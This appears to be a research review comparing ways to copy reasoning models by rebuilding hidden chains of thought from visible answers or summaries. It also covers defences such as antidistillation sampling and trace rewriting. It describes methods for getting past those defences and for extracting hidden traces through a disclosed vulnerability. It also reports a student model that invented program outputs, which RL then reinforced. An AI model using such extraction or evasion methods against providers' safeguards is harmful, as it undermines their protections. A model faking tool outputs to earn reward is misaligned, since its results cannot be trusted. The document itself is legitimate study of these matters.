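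The writer of a rebuilt trace knows the answer from the start, but the student trained on it won't know the answer when solving a problem. Checking the trace's final answer cannot reveal this weakness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm it can do in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, write two sets of traces for 935 mathematics problems. For one set, it saw only the problem. For the other, it also saw the correct answer and had to write reasoning that reached it. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained a copy of the same model on each set.

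Training on traces written without the answer left the model's MATH-500 score unchanged at about 95%. Training on traces written to reach a given answer lowered the score by 16.2 points, to 78.9%. On recent AIME exams, the model trained on these answer-guided traces scored 27.2 points lower than the other. It also failed to finish 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems within its token limit, compared with 0.4% for the other model.

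Many of the harmful traces gave the answer near the beginning and then argued for it. Lee and colleagues trained one student on the traces that mentioned the answer in their first fifth and another on the rest. The first scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. Traces that start from the answer contain little searching, because the model writing them already had it, and a student that imitates them struggles when it has to find an answer itself. Nearly all of the loss disappeared when the researchers showed the model the answer but did not tell it to argue towards that answer.

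Telling the writer to conceal the answer can make the problem worse. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far each token of a trace depends on the answer by comparing the writer's uncertainty about the next token with and without the answer in view. Instructions to conceal the answer removed some of its words from the trace but increased this dependence, because the writer had to keep track of what it was avoiding. When the writer first planned the kinds of step it would take, without their content, the dependence fell and students scored up to 10 points higher than with concealment.

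These results may explain why Zhang and colleagues' trained model did so much better than one that was only asked for a trace. The trained model had learned from R1's real traces, which R1 wrote before it had an answer, so its imitations would contain false starts and checks. But it still saw the answer when rebuilding a trace, and nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap between rebuilt and real traces comes from this.

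The size of the harm also depends on the student. Qwen3-8B could already reason at length and solve 95% of the problems, so its score could fall a long way but barely rise. A student that hasn't learned to write long traces may benefit even from flawed ones.

### Answers as partial traces

An "answer" can contain very different amounts of information. Lee and colleagues gave their writer only the final result, such as a number. The visible answer of a commercial reasoning model is usually a written solution with its main steps in order. The one in DeepSeek's published example left out only the rechecks. Such an answer is a partial trace, so a model that rebuilds the rest often has only small gaps to fill.

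*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) makes use of this by rebuilding traces for closed models from the questions and visible answers, without summaries. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that the less detailed the answer, the more the rebuilt trace depends on the habits of the model doing the rebuilding. The paper adds little evidence about how well models learn from such traces. They checked that the complete system ran on a single MATH-500 problem, but did not train a student model to see whether it improved.

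In a November paper, *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much an answer reveals about the trace behind it. They trained one model to rebuild traces for many teachers, using the open traces of four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen). For problems on which two teachers gave the same final result, they rebuilt a trace from each teacher's written answer. Another language model then judged which rebuilt trace was closer to the first teacher's real trace.

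If the wording of an answer carried no information about the trace behind it, the trace rebuilt from the teacher's own answer would win half the time. It won 57% to 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and about 61% for MiMo, a model not used in the training. So a written answer carries some information about the particular trace that produced it, but not much. The judge also considered phrasing and notation, so part of the resemblance may be stylistic.

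Shen and colleagues then tested how useful rebuilt traces are for training. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model, and one of the teachers was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, whose traces are hidden.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.22 | 15.00 |
| Luna's answers | 42.82 | 23.40 |
| Luna's answers with rebuilt traces | 51.75 | 29.80 |
| DeepSeek's answers with rebuilt traces | 57.85 | 33.20 |
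| DeepSeek's answers with its real traces | 49.28 | 23.00 |

Luna's visible answers account for about three fifths of the total gain on both tests, and the rebuilt traces for the rest. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student, by contrast, got slightly worse when it trained on answers alone. That student was a chat model that could already write worked solutions, while Shen and colleagues started from a base model that had not learned to answer questions. The base model got only 0.2% on a four-option science quiz, where guessing would get 25%, so it must have been failing to reply in a form the test could score. Some of its later improvement probably came just from learning how to answer.

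The hidden teacher was again no better than an open one. Training on traces rebuilt from DeepSeek's answers gave higher scores on both tests than training on traces rebuilt from Luna's. The rebuilt DeepSeek traces also beat DeepSeek's real ones, perhaps because they suited the student better. Very small students often do badly with a strong model's long traces, and here a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rebuilt ones. Across four open teachers and three tests of mathematics and science, rebuilt traces did better than real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

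A provider could make traces harder to rebuild by shortening its answers. That would hurt its product more than hiding the trace did, since many customers want the explanation as much as the result. In programming, the provider may not be able to shorten answers at all, because the customer is paying for the complete program.

### Attempts with a much stronger teacher

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), an October paper by an independent researcher, used the strongest teachers with hidden chains of thought in any of these experiments, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Wang trained a model to write traces in the style of the Qwen family, because the student was a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The 5,000 training examples came from programming sessions. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are tests of short programming problems.

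| Teacher's answers | Traces | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5's own | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| Fable 5 | Rebuilt by Wang's method | 68.29 | 59.52 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Rebuilt by Wang's method | 59.15 | 60.05 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Rebuilt by Zhang and colleagues' method | 3.66 | 6.61 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max's own | 46.95 | 24.60 |

Wang concludes that training a student on rebuilt traces can work better than training it on the real ones. On HumanEval+ the difference is six problems out of 164, and the training was too unstable for that to mean much. The student trained on Fable 5's own traces scored 66% partway through, fell to 34% and recovered to 65% by the end. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing, since it held at all five points where Wang measured it. Each score comes from a single training run.

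Wang may also have compared the rebuilt traces with summaries rather than with Fable 5's raw traces. The Fable 5 text came from a public collection of programming sessions, and Anthropic normally returns only summaries. Summaries had already proved to be poor training text for Zhang and colleagues' student.

The last row of the table bears on Zhang and colleagues' reply. Qwen3.8-Max is a strong model whose traces Wang could use freely, but its own traces and answers produced a much worse student than rebuilt traces with the answers of Fable 5 or GPT-6.1-Sol. This fits the idea that rebuilding helps when the hidden teacher is far ahead, but the comparison changes the traces as well as the answers. Wang also had Qwen3.8-Max write new answers to follow the rebuilt traces, and reports, without giving figures, that the student did about as well as with Fable 5's answers. So the student didn't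 need the stronger teacher's answers in its training text. But the traces had apparently been rebuilt from such answers, so the test doesn't show how much the stronger teacher contributed. The student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own traces was also unstable. It reached 52% on MBPP+, only a few points behind the others' final scores, before it began to repeat itself in loops.

Wang's table has no scores for the untrained student or for one trained on answers alone, so it can't show how much the student learned from the traces. The paper also advertises a service that supplies rebuilt traces, which gives its author an interest in the result.

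Both later papers reran Zhang and colleagues' method, with poor results. In Wang's experiment it left the student almost unable to program. In Shen and colleagues' rerun with DeepSeek's answers, the student scored 28.51% on GSM8K and 17.00% on MATH-500, barely more than before training. Neither rerun matched the original conditions. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the traces with a smaller model and without summaries, and Wang tested programming, where Zhang and colleagues had already found little or no benefit. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. Even so, a copier could not assume that the original paper's gains would carry over to a different student or subject.

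## Exact traces against summaries: the Oxford and OpenAI experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their students straight after fine-tuning, but a company that copied a rival's model would probably go on to train the copy with RL. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oxford, added this step. They found that after RL, a student trained on traces rebuilt from summaries solved hard problems about as well as one trained on full traces. Two months later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an apparently opposite result. In its experiment on programming and security, students trained on full traces still did clearly better after RL than those trained on summaries. The two results suggest very different answers about how much a provider protects by showing only summaries.

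### Judging a defence after RL

Researchers had usually judged defences against copying by the student model's score right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is too early, because a copier cares about the finished model. They count three cycles of fine-tuning followed by RL in DeepSeek's training of R1, and a copier could follow the same recipe using a rival's outputs as the fine-tuning data. The American think tank CNAS (2026) also names fine-tuning and RL as the later stages of training most relevant to adversarial distillation. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that developers refine distilled models with extensive RL, which now accounts for a larger share of the final performance.

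Javaheri and colleagues found that combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so a copier has good reason to use both. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, another test of competition problems.

| Student | Untrained | RL only | Distillation only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
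| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 34.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 64.5 | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2.2 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 30.5 |

Distilling before RL added more than six points for Gemma and Llama, but at most 1.3 for the Qwen models. Qwen models are poorly suited to this kind of test because RL can improve them even when the rewards are spurious.

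The combination works because distillation widens the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, and RL makes the student solve them more often. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* calls this range the "reasoning boundary" and measures it by sampling 256 answers to each question and estimating the chance of at least one correct answer in up to 128 attempts.

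A wider range gives RL more successes to reinforce. If distillation raises a student's success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success rises from about 2% to 28%.

Fine-tuning widens the range because it heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher does. Suppose a teacher finds greatest common divisors by factoring half the time and by Euclid's algorithm the other half. One student factors in 98% of its attempts, uses Euclid's algorithm in 1% and goes wrong in 1%. A second student uses each method 40% of the time and goes wrong in 20% of its attempts. The fine-tuning loss, the average of −log *p* over the teacher's choices, is 2.31 for the first student and 0.92 for the second. Fine-tuning therefore favours the second student, even though it makes more mistakes, because it has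 kept both of the teacher's methods. RL rewards only correct answers, so it favours the first student, which is right 99% of the time.

Javaheri and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *D*(*p*‖*q*) be the average of log *p* − log *q* over texts drawn from *p*. Apart from sampling noise, fine-tuning reduces *D*(teacher‖student), which becomes very large if the student almost never writes something that the teacher often writes. RL with a bonus for varied output reduces *D*(student‖ideal), where the ideal model favours all correct answers equally. A student can score well on this measure while rarely giving some correct answers, as long as it gives others. The researchers offer this only as a speculative explanation of why RL often fails to widen the range.

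The one model that learned more from distillation than from RL was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. It tended to write a Python program and then make up the program's output. The invented output was often right, so RL reinforced the habit. Distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no such programs.

A defence can therefore lower a student's score after distillation without weakening the finished copy, if the student has still learned to solve new problems occasionally. Mild antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's text to make it less useful for training, failed in this way with one of the Oxford students. *The Distillation Game* (2026) also finds that the usual tests overstate how well defences work. In its experiments, students that gave more weight to the most useful examples recovered much more of the teacher's ability than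 those tests measure.

### Summaries written out in full

For the main test, Javaheri and colleagues used an open teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, so they could compare results against its full traces. One model summarised the traces, and a small Llama chat model with no special training expanded each summary into a complete solution. The student, the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, trained on either about 8,000 of these rebuilt traces or the full traces for the same questions, and then went through RL.

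| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, then RL | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, after a second round of both | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

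Before RL, the student trained on full traces was ahead of the student trained on rebuilt traces on every test. After RL, the student trained on rebuilt traces was 1.1 points behind on Minerva Math and 1.6 points (eight problems) ahead on MATH-500. On these two tests, both students beat the one that had only RL.

The gap remained on GSM8K, which has much easier problems. The student trained on rebuilt traces finished 12 points behind and did worse than it would have with RL alone. The researchers give more weight to the hard tests because someone copying a model mainly wants abilities that their own model lacks. A second round of distillation and RL, on harder questions, removed the loss on GSM8K but opened gaps of 2.6 and 1.8 points on the other two tests. Full traces may have some advantage that did not appear after one round.

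Gaps this small are hard to interpret, since two very similar distillation runs of the paper's smallest Qwen student have averages that differ by 2.2 points. On the two harder tests, full traces also added only about five points to what RL achieved by itself, so rebuilt traces half as useful would have lowered the student's scores by only two or three points.

Further checks show that the student needed the teacher's information in the form of worked steps. When the small Llama model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training the student on them added nothing on the hard tests after RL. Training on the unaltered summaries raised the student's score at first, but after RL the student did no better than with RL alone. The teacher's contribution is clearer here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because a weak model did the rebuilding, whereas most of the gain in their experiment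 depended on R1.

### Claude, GPT-5 mini and Gemini

Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the test with three closed teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the answers and summaries that customers receive. They also obtained full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini through a vulnerability that they disclosed to the companies. The vulnerability no longer worked on Gemini, so they could not compare its rebuilt traces with the originals. More than 99% of the Claude and GPT-5 mini traces matched the provider's reported reasoning token count in length, which is good evidence that the text was complete.

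After distillation on full traces, the Llama student averaged 19.4% with Claude as its teacher and 19.9% with GPT-5 mini. RL raised these scores to 29.1% and 28.8%. The researchers report that students trained on rebuilt traces performed similarly after RL. On GSM8K, students scored higher with Claude's rebuilt traces than with its full ones, but somewhat lower with GPT-5 mini's rebuilt traces than with its full ones.

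The full-trace scores suggest that this student could not make much use of a strong teacher. GPT-5 mini solves about 92% of MATH-500, but the student reached 17.2% when trained on its full traces and 19.4% when trained on traces from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the student learned no more from GPT-5 mini's complete reasoning than from Qwen's, omissions in a rebuilt version were unlikely to affect its score. The format of the training text also mattered, since the final averages with full traces fell by two to three points when the researchers left out the marker that opens the reasoning section.

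The questions were also easy for these teachers. Claude's median trace was 175 tokens long, and only 430 at the highest effort setting. (Full traces from that setting produced slightly better students, at about 2.6 times the cost.) One training question asks in how many orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas, one piece a day. GPT-5 mini's summary leaves almost nothing to rebuild, because it includes the formula 7!/(3! × 2! × 2!), the calculation 5040/24 = 210, and a check by a second method, 35 × 6.

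### OpenAI's test on security work

OpenAI used a much stronger teacher and let its students reason at much greater length. According to 日本時事新聞, the teacher was an "Astra-class" model working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same starting model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both a small amount of RL that rewarded correct results.

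OpenAI tested the models on two security benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browser components and similar software. The table gives the scores, in per cent, at the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens.

| Test | Summaries | Full traces | Lead of full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
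| ExploitBench, after RL | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

The SEC-bench Pro result supports the Oxford argument about when to judge a defence. Before RL, the student trained on summaries could do almost nothing on this test, so hiding the traces would have looked very effective. After light RL, it scored more than twice what the student trained on full traces had scored before RL. The full-trace student still led after RL, by less than before on SEC-bench Pro and by more on ExploitBench.

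The order reversed at a smaller budget of about 16,000 tokens, where, after RL, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) accordingly says that the full-trace advantage after RL persisted at higher budgets. The full-trace student had probably learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Its score rose 22.4 points between this budget and the largest, compared with 8.2 for the other student, so the full traces seem to have taught it to make good use of extra thinking.

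Even the better student was far from matching the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to the headline of The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026).

OpenAI concludes that large quantities of full traces can transfer skills beyond the original tasks, even when those tasks were permitted. The teacher did defensive work, while ExploitBench rewards attacks. The concern is reasonable, though finding a weakness to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. The news reports give no scores for the starting model or for a copy trained only with RL, so they don't show how much either student learned from the teacher.

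### How both results can hold

The two experiments tested different uses of a summary. Javaheri and colleagues had a model turn the summaries into worked solutions, while the reports of OpenAI's experiment mention no such step. In both experiments, full traces beat plain summaries after RL. But a well-informed copier wouldn't train on plain summaries, which had ruined Zhang and colleagues' student model. OpenAI's result therefore leaves open whether full traces are better than summaries used well, for example by first turning them into worked solutions.

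Different token limits may explain much of the remaining difference. The Oxford student models could write at most 2,048 tokens when answering a test question. OpenAI's could write up to 520,000, and at 16,000 tokens, training on full traces was still a disadvantage on ExploitBench. The counts are not strictly comparable because OpenAI weights its tokens. If full traces mainly teach a model to keep a long investigation on course, the Oxford test could not have detected that benefit.

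Long traces are also harder to rebuild from a summary. A 100-token summary of a 175-token trace is more than half as long as the trace, but a 1,000-token summary of a 50,000-token trace is only 2% as long and may leave out most of the failed attempts. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to work out the missing steps, but in security work the next step may depend on how a particular program reacted to the last one, and a model without that information can only guess.

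Javaheri and colleagues nevertheless expect their result to extend to agents. Besides the summaries, a customer can see an agent's many intermediate outputs, such as the commands it runs. If an agent tries one input, the program crashes, and the agent then tries a slightly shorter input, the commands alone reveal much of its reasoning. The researchers tested only mathematics, so this remains a prediction.

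The students' abilities probably differed too. OpenAI's student is unnamed in the reports, but a model that scores 36% on ExploitBench is presumably much more capable than Oxford's 3-billion-parameter Llama. Li, Yue and colleagues had found that Llama students learned better from short traces at 3 billion parameters, the size of the Oxford student, and better from long ones at 8 billion.

It is harder to predict what more RL would have done to OpenAI's students. Lee and colleagues observed that rebuilt traces tend to state an answer early and then argue for it. RL can correct this fault because such an attempt earns no reward when the answer is wrong. RL also lets a student discover steps that a summary omitted, which would narrow the gap. But if the full traces have enabled a student to solve more problems, RL has more successes to reinforce, and the gap could grow, as it did on ExploitBench.

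### What each side has published

OpenAI has an interest in its result. It hides its traces and has worked to stop people extracting them, but this protects its models much less if a copier can do as well with summaries. It reports that the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 54.0% to 0.2% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 日本時事新聞, it also supports legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models. But OpenAI also published the reversal at small allowances, which weakens its case.

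The news reports don't give the size of OpenAI's student model, the number or length of the training traces, the amount of RL or the number of training runs. Even with these details, outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because they don't have the traces. OpenAI plans further tests with other student models and training procedures.

Javaheri and colleagues have less money at stake, though a paper that breaks a widely used defence attracts more attention than one that confirms it works. They published their code, except for the part that extracted the closed models' traces, so others can repeat the test with the open teacher. The study's main weakness is that its comparison of summaries with full traces depends on a single student. Qwen students ended with the same scores whether they had trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or neither, and two other base models performed too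 poorly for a useful test.

### An experiment to decide between them

A better test would use a strong teacher whose full traces the experimenters are free to use, and would include both short mathematics problems and long programming or security tasks. Copies of the same student would train on the teacher's visible answers and actions from the same work, either alone or with plain summaries, rebuilt traces or full traces. One more copy would get no distillation. All the copies would then go through RL, with tests before it starts, after a small amount of training and once their scores stop rising. Repeating this with students of different sizes, for example 3, 30 and 300 billion parameters, would show whether full traces help larger students more.

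Each student would need to be tested at several token limits, since the order of OpenAI's students changed with the limit. The tests would also need to be large, because at an accuracy of around 20%, it takes roughly 3,000 problems to distinguish a two-point gap from chance, before allowing for differences between training runs.

The most informative comparison would be between students trained on rebuilt traces and students trained on full traces, on the long tasks. If RL closed the gap between them, the Oxford conclusion would extend to the work that providers most want to protect. If the gap remained however long RL continued, full traces would contain something that summaries don't convey and the student can't find for itself. The student with rebuilt traces might instead catch up, but only with, say, three times as much RL. Hiding the trace would then raise a copier's computing costs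 but wouldn't prevent the copying. The experimenters should therefore record how much RL each student needs to reach a given score, as well as its final score.

OpenAI could run this experiment most easily, because it already has the traces and the computing power. An academic group could use a strong open-weight model as the teacher and treat its traces as hidden, as Zhang and colleagues did with R1. But RL on long tasks would take far more computing power than the Oxford group had for its mathematics problems.

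## Antidistillation sampling: traces altered to resist imitation

Instead of hiding its model's reasoning, a provider can show a complete trace that is poor training data for a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this while the teacher model generates the trace. At many points in a trace, several next tokens would serve equally well, and the method steers the teacher towards those that would most harm a student trained on it.

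### Scoring each token by the harm it does

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a proxy student with weights θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the proxy's loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, where a higher loss means worse performance. Training the proxy for one tiny step on a candidate token *x* would shift θ and so change ℓ slightly. The harm Δ(*x*) is the rise in ℓ divided by the size of the step.

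The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *q*(*x*)/τ + λΔ(*x*)),

where *q*(*x*) is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ is the strength of the defence. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary sampling.

Calculating Δ directly would be hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the provider would need 100,000 trial steps, each followed by a test on the whole protected task, to choose a single token. But for a very small step, Δ(*x*) is the inner product of two gradients, those of ℓ and of log *p*(*x* | θ), where *p* is the proxy's probability. An inner product is the same in either order. So instead of training on *x* and measuring the loss, the provider can move the weights in the direction that raises the loss and measure what happens to *x*:

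Δ(*x*) ≈ (log *p*(*x* | θ + ε*g*) − log *p*(*x* | θ)) / ε.

Here *g* is the gradient of ℓ and ε is a small number, 0.0001 in the experiments. In effect, the provider makes a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the task. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would make a student worse. The provider computes *g* once, then scores every candidate token with two passes through the small proxy.

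Suppose the teacher would start its next step with "Divide" 60% of the time and "Perhaps" 40%. The proxy gives each word 50%, and its worsened copy gives them 49.995% and 50.005%, so Δ is about −1 for "Divide" and +1 for "Perhaps". With τ and λ both at 1, the weights are 0.6 × *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.22 and 0.4 × *e* ≈ 1.09, and the teacher now writes "Perhaps" 83% of the time. The defence has much less effect when the teacher gives one token a very high probability. If Δ is −1 for a correct digit and +1 for the alternatives, a digit at 99.9% only falls to 99.3%. But at λ = 4 it falls to 25%, and the teacher starts making arithmetic errors.

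### What the teacher loses

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model of similar size as the student. They compared antidistillation sampling with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its text worse to learn from. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its accuracy before distillation left the teacher solving only 20% of the problems. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher still solved 70%.

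Their sample traces show problems that the accuracy figure doesn't measure. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, a trace about saving for a wallet reads normally, apart from a slip that is corrected at once. At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales begins with the word "fiber" repeated, followed by an apology for being able to provide only XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call one another. The solution after it is correct, so the test counts the response as a success. At 28%, the text is mostly incoherent fragments about rodents and alcohol, with stray Chinese characters. For this reason, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should measure whether the traces are still fluent and usable, as well as the teacher's accuracy.

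### Other ways to alter a trace

In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrained only the teacher's last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible token. The training favours both correct answers and reasoning tokens that proxy students would not have predicted. One defended teacher stayed within 2.4 points of its original accuracy on four tests, while a small Gemma student fell by 39 points on a test of common sense. The starting point of that fall is unclear, because the paper describes the comparison model once as the student before distillation and once as a student of the undefended teacher. When Li, Tan and colleagues made the preference for unpredicted tokens about three times as strong, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero.

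Another approach is to edit the finished trace without changing the teacher. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, trained a small model to delete self-talk such as "Hmm" and to put each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. For example, "1071 − 2 × 462 = 147" might become "The remainder is 147, because 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147." A reader gets the same information, but a student that imitates the second version has to write 147 before doing the subtraction. Deleting self-talk matters because words like "Wait" remain unlikely to a student throughout training, so they keep having a large effect on it. The edits lowered a 32-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 54.2% to 46.9%, a drop of about two problems out of 30.

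*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. One language model rewrote the traces, and another searched for the instruction that made the rewritten text worst for training proxy students. Student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, and the teacher's often rose. *The Distillation Game* then examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median length had dropped from 240 words to two. The search had scored instructions only by the damage to students, not by readability, and had apparently led to deleting almost all of the trace, which amounts to hiding it.

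Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, wanted a defence that copiers would not notice, since copiers can filter out altered text if they spot it. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, an alteration becomes easier to detect in proportion to the number of tokens changed, so they looked for a few important sentences to alter. Their method, TraceGuard, deletes sentences that start with words such as "Wait" or "Alright", where a trace tends to plan or change direction. It needs no proxy student and doesn't change the answer, so the teacher's accuracy on the MATH benchmark stayed at 66.9%. Deleting up to 50 such sentences per trace lowered a Llama student's score from 20.9% to 15.8%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score to 15.5%, but it also lowered the teacher's accuracy to 53.7%.

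This paper, which Savani co-wrote, concedes that antidistillation sampling often makes traces grammatically incoherent. It also criticises *DOGe* for producing traces that users find hard to follow. The successful *DOGe* traces contain extra doubts and redundant checks, while TraceGuard and the method of Ding and colleagues remove such passages, so either adding or removing them can make a trace worse for teaching.

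### Students that choose what to learn from

Most of these results come from a passive student, which trains on every trace equally. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues had the student estimate, at each training step, how much each trace would lower its loss on a set of trusted examples, and give the more useful traces more weight. In antidistillation sampling, the provider uses nearly the same calculation with the sign reversed to find tokens that would harm the student's training.

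They also built a defence that needs less computation, Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's. It avoids tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, because the proxy would learn most from them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, at settings that lower the teacher's accuracy by at most six percentage points.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate a trace |
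|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers a passive student's accuracy by 23 points but an adaptive student's by only five, about as much as it lowers the teacher's. To adapt, the copier needs some reliable examples of the task but no further queries. Crude filters that removed traces with unexpected scripts or long repetitions recovered far less of the lost accuracy. The defence is also sensitive to the choice of proxy. When Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues used a smaller proxy without adjusting λ, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%.

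Simpler measures work too. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues deleted repeated passages from the altered traces before training. This raised the student above its pre-distillation accuracy at every setting that left the teacher at 70% or better on GSM8K. They then asked some questions again when the first answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three mildest of five settings. Supplying the start of the model's reply, where a service allows it, added about five more points.

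A limit on queries would not easily prevent this, because honest customers of a degraded teacher also have to ask again after a wrong answer, and they have to do so more often as the defence gets stronger. A limit that leaves room for these repeats would let the copier make just as many.

Libon and colleagues conclude that whether a defence is broken can be judged only after specifying what the copier may do. They want every claim of protection to state the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and the details of the interface, such as what customers can send and whether they see token probabilities. This matters in practice because companies already alter some outputs. According to the paper, leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code showed that the company inserts invented tool definitions into some sessions.

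### Poisoned traces followed by RL

Javaheri and colleagues argue that a realistic copier would continue training with RL, so they tested whether the damage from antidistillation sampling lasts through RL. They used three strengths of the method, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. The first student was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. In an appendix, they repeat the test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a larger teacher. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

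| Traces | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RL only) | – | 40.3 | – | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low poisoning | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High poisoning | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

Javaheri and colleagues emphasise the Qwen result, where RL erased the harm from low and mild poisoning. But this student reached 40.3% with RL alone, so even the unaltered traces had added almost nothing by the end, and poisoning had little benefit to remove. The best evidence that RL erases the harm comes from Minerva Math, where the students trained on unaltered, low-poisoning and mild-poisoning traces all finished at about 39%, compared with 37% for RL alone.

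The Llama student did gain from unaltered traces, and poisoning was effective against it. After RL, low poisoning left it 5.6 points behind the student with unaltered traces and two points behind one that had only RL, so the copier would have done better without the poisoned traces. Javaheri and colleagues accept that the defence can sometimes be effective, but suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. They could have tested this with unaltered traces from a teacher that is 10% less accurate. Their stronger objection is practical. Weaker settings did the Llama student no harm even before RL, and few providers would give up a tenth of their model's accuracy to hinder copiers.

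### Readable to people, hard for models to learn from

There are good reasons to think a trace could inform a reader but fail to teach a student model. People can take in a conclusion before the argument for it, as they do with a lemma and its proof, while a model has to write its steps in an order that lets it compute each one. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports this, since students did much worse after training on traces that gave the answer early. A reader might well prefer such traces. Conversely, traces with half of their digits wrong are useless to a reader checking a sum, but Qwen learned almost as well from them as from correct ones.

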